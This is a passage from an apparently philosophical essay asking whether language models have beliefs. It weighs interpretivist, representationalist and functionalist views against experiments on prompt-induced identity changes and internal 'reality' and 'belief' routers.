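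Some philosophers reject the third premise. *Fictionalism about Personas* argues that a persona is a fictional character the model generates, and that the view that the model really has the persona's mental states can't explain how training would produce them. Herrmann and Levinstein answer this kind of argument by comparing training to evolution. Evolution selected people for having descendants, not for knowing the truth, yet people keep track of many truths because it helps. A network trained to predict text might do the same, since tracking what is true can help it predict much of what people write. Beliefs are therefore possible, but this doesn't settle whether they would belong to the network or to the assistant.

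### Beliefs that change with the prompt

Smith and colleagues describe a further obstacle, since a prompt can apparently change what a model believes. They told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it was very hard to get Gemini to say anything else under ordinary questioning. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it did not hold on to the identity this way. Gemini also easily dropped more theatrical roles, such as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. It almost always identified itself as Gemini again after a single message telling it to stop role-playing and describe itself.

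Smith and colleagues infer that some prompts start a game while others change the model's belief about itself. They conclude that model beliefs are much less stable than those of people or animals. Congdon goes further and argues that a quasi-belief that one prompt can reverse is better called a context-dependent prediction than a psychological state.

That seems too strong in the case of Gemini. A system prompt is among the best evidence a model has about which model it is, and a believer should change its mind on good evidence. The conversation about chakras is more troubling because it reversed the model's answers without good evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must be stable over time, noting that philosophers agree much more about what a person's beliefs should be like at one moment than over time. A cautious researcher could say what a model treats as true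 *in a given conversation* and test separately how far that carries over to others.

Two other problems make it harder to infer beliefs in a language model than in a dog. We can usually assume that a dog wants food, but nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything. A dog also does things besides bark, while a chatbot only produces text, so if it contradicts itself, we can't look to its other behavior to tell which statement is its real view. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act. If a coding agent says that a file is safe to delete but makes a backup first, the backup is some evidence that it doesn't believe what it said.

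### What different theories of belief would accept

*Interpretivists* hold that a system believes something if treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour well enough. For them, Smolin and Wilder's results come close to showing that capable models have beliefs, and separation matters only because it makes a model's answers more predictable. Smith and colleagues also take this approach, and accept that it often leaves the exact content of a belief unsettled. For example, someone who says they left their keycard at home may believe neither that it is on the bed nor that it is in a coat pocket.

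In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita presses the usual objection that interpretivism attributes too many mental states to machines. Smith and colleagues mention the extreme example of a giant table that stores a language model's answers to a long list of questions, and so would behave exactly as the model does on those questions. Interpretivists could reply that the table has no answers to questions outside the list, whereas Smolin and Wilder's predictions held up for kinds of decision and areas they had not used to fit them. But this reply excludes only small tables, because a larger one could store answers for those cases too.

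*Representationalists* require an internal state that represents what the system believes, perhaps a sentence in the mind's own code. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. Some of these theories concern the information a state carries, and others concern its causes or purpose. The value slot and the routers are the kind of evidence representationalists need. But representing the cup as red isn't enough for believing that it is red, since someone reading a story about a red cup also represents it that way. Goldstein and Levinstein also look for dispositions to act, and call the data "not decisive".

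*Functionalists*, including Nichols and Stich, ask whether the representation has the causes and effects of a belief. The experiment with Anna and Ben matters so much to them because they would want to know whether changing the colour a model reports also changes what it infers. There is currently good behavioural evidence that capable models' reports and choices are consistent with each other, but the evidence from inside two small models is mixed on whether one state produces both.

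### What a separating mechanism is evidence for

If researchers find a separating mechanism and show by deleting it that the model's answers depend on it, they have strong evidence that the model doesn't simply confuse what is true with what someone thinks. They can also check whether that mechanism failed if the model later gives the colour Anna believes in as the real one.

The mechanism also gives researchers a place to look for beliefs. The Decoder reports that Chalmers distinguishes finding concepts in a system, such as "bridge", from finding *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that the bridge is red. A probe that detects "blue" has found a concept, but a router comes closer to an attitude because it helps determine whether the model presents "the cup is blue" as a fact or as Anna's opinion.

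An experimenter could test whether what the reality router selects also guides action. The model would control a robot arm, with the task of putting the red cup on a tray. The text would describe one cup that is red but that Anna thinks is blue, and another that is blue but that Anna thinks is red. The experimenter would replace the reality router with the belief router at the moment the model chooses a cup, without asking it anything about colours. If the arm still picked up the cup that is really red, the router would probably be part of how the model answers questions about colours. If the arm picked up the other cup, the same mechanism would be guiding the model's actions, as the second premise requires.
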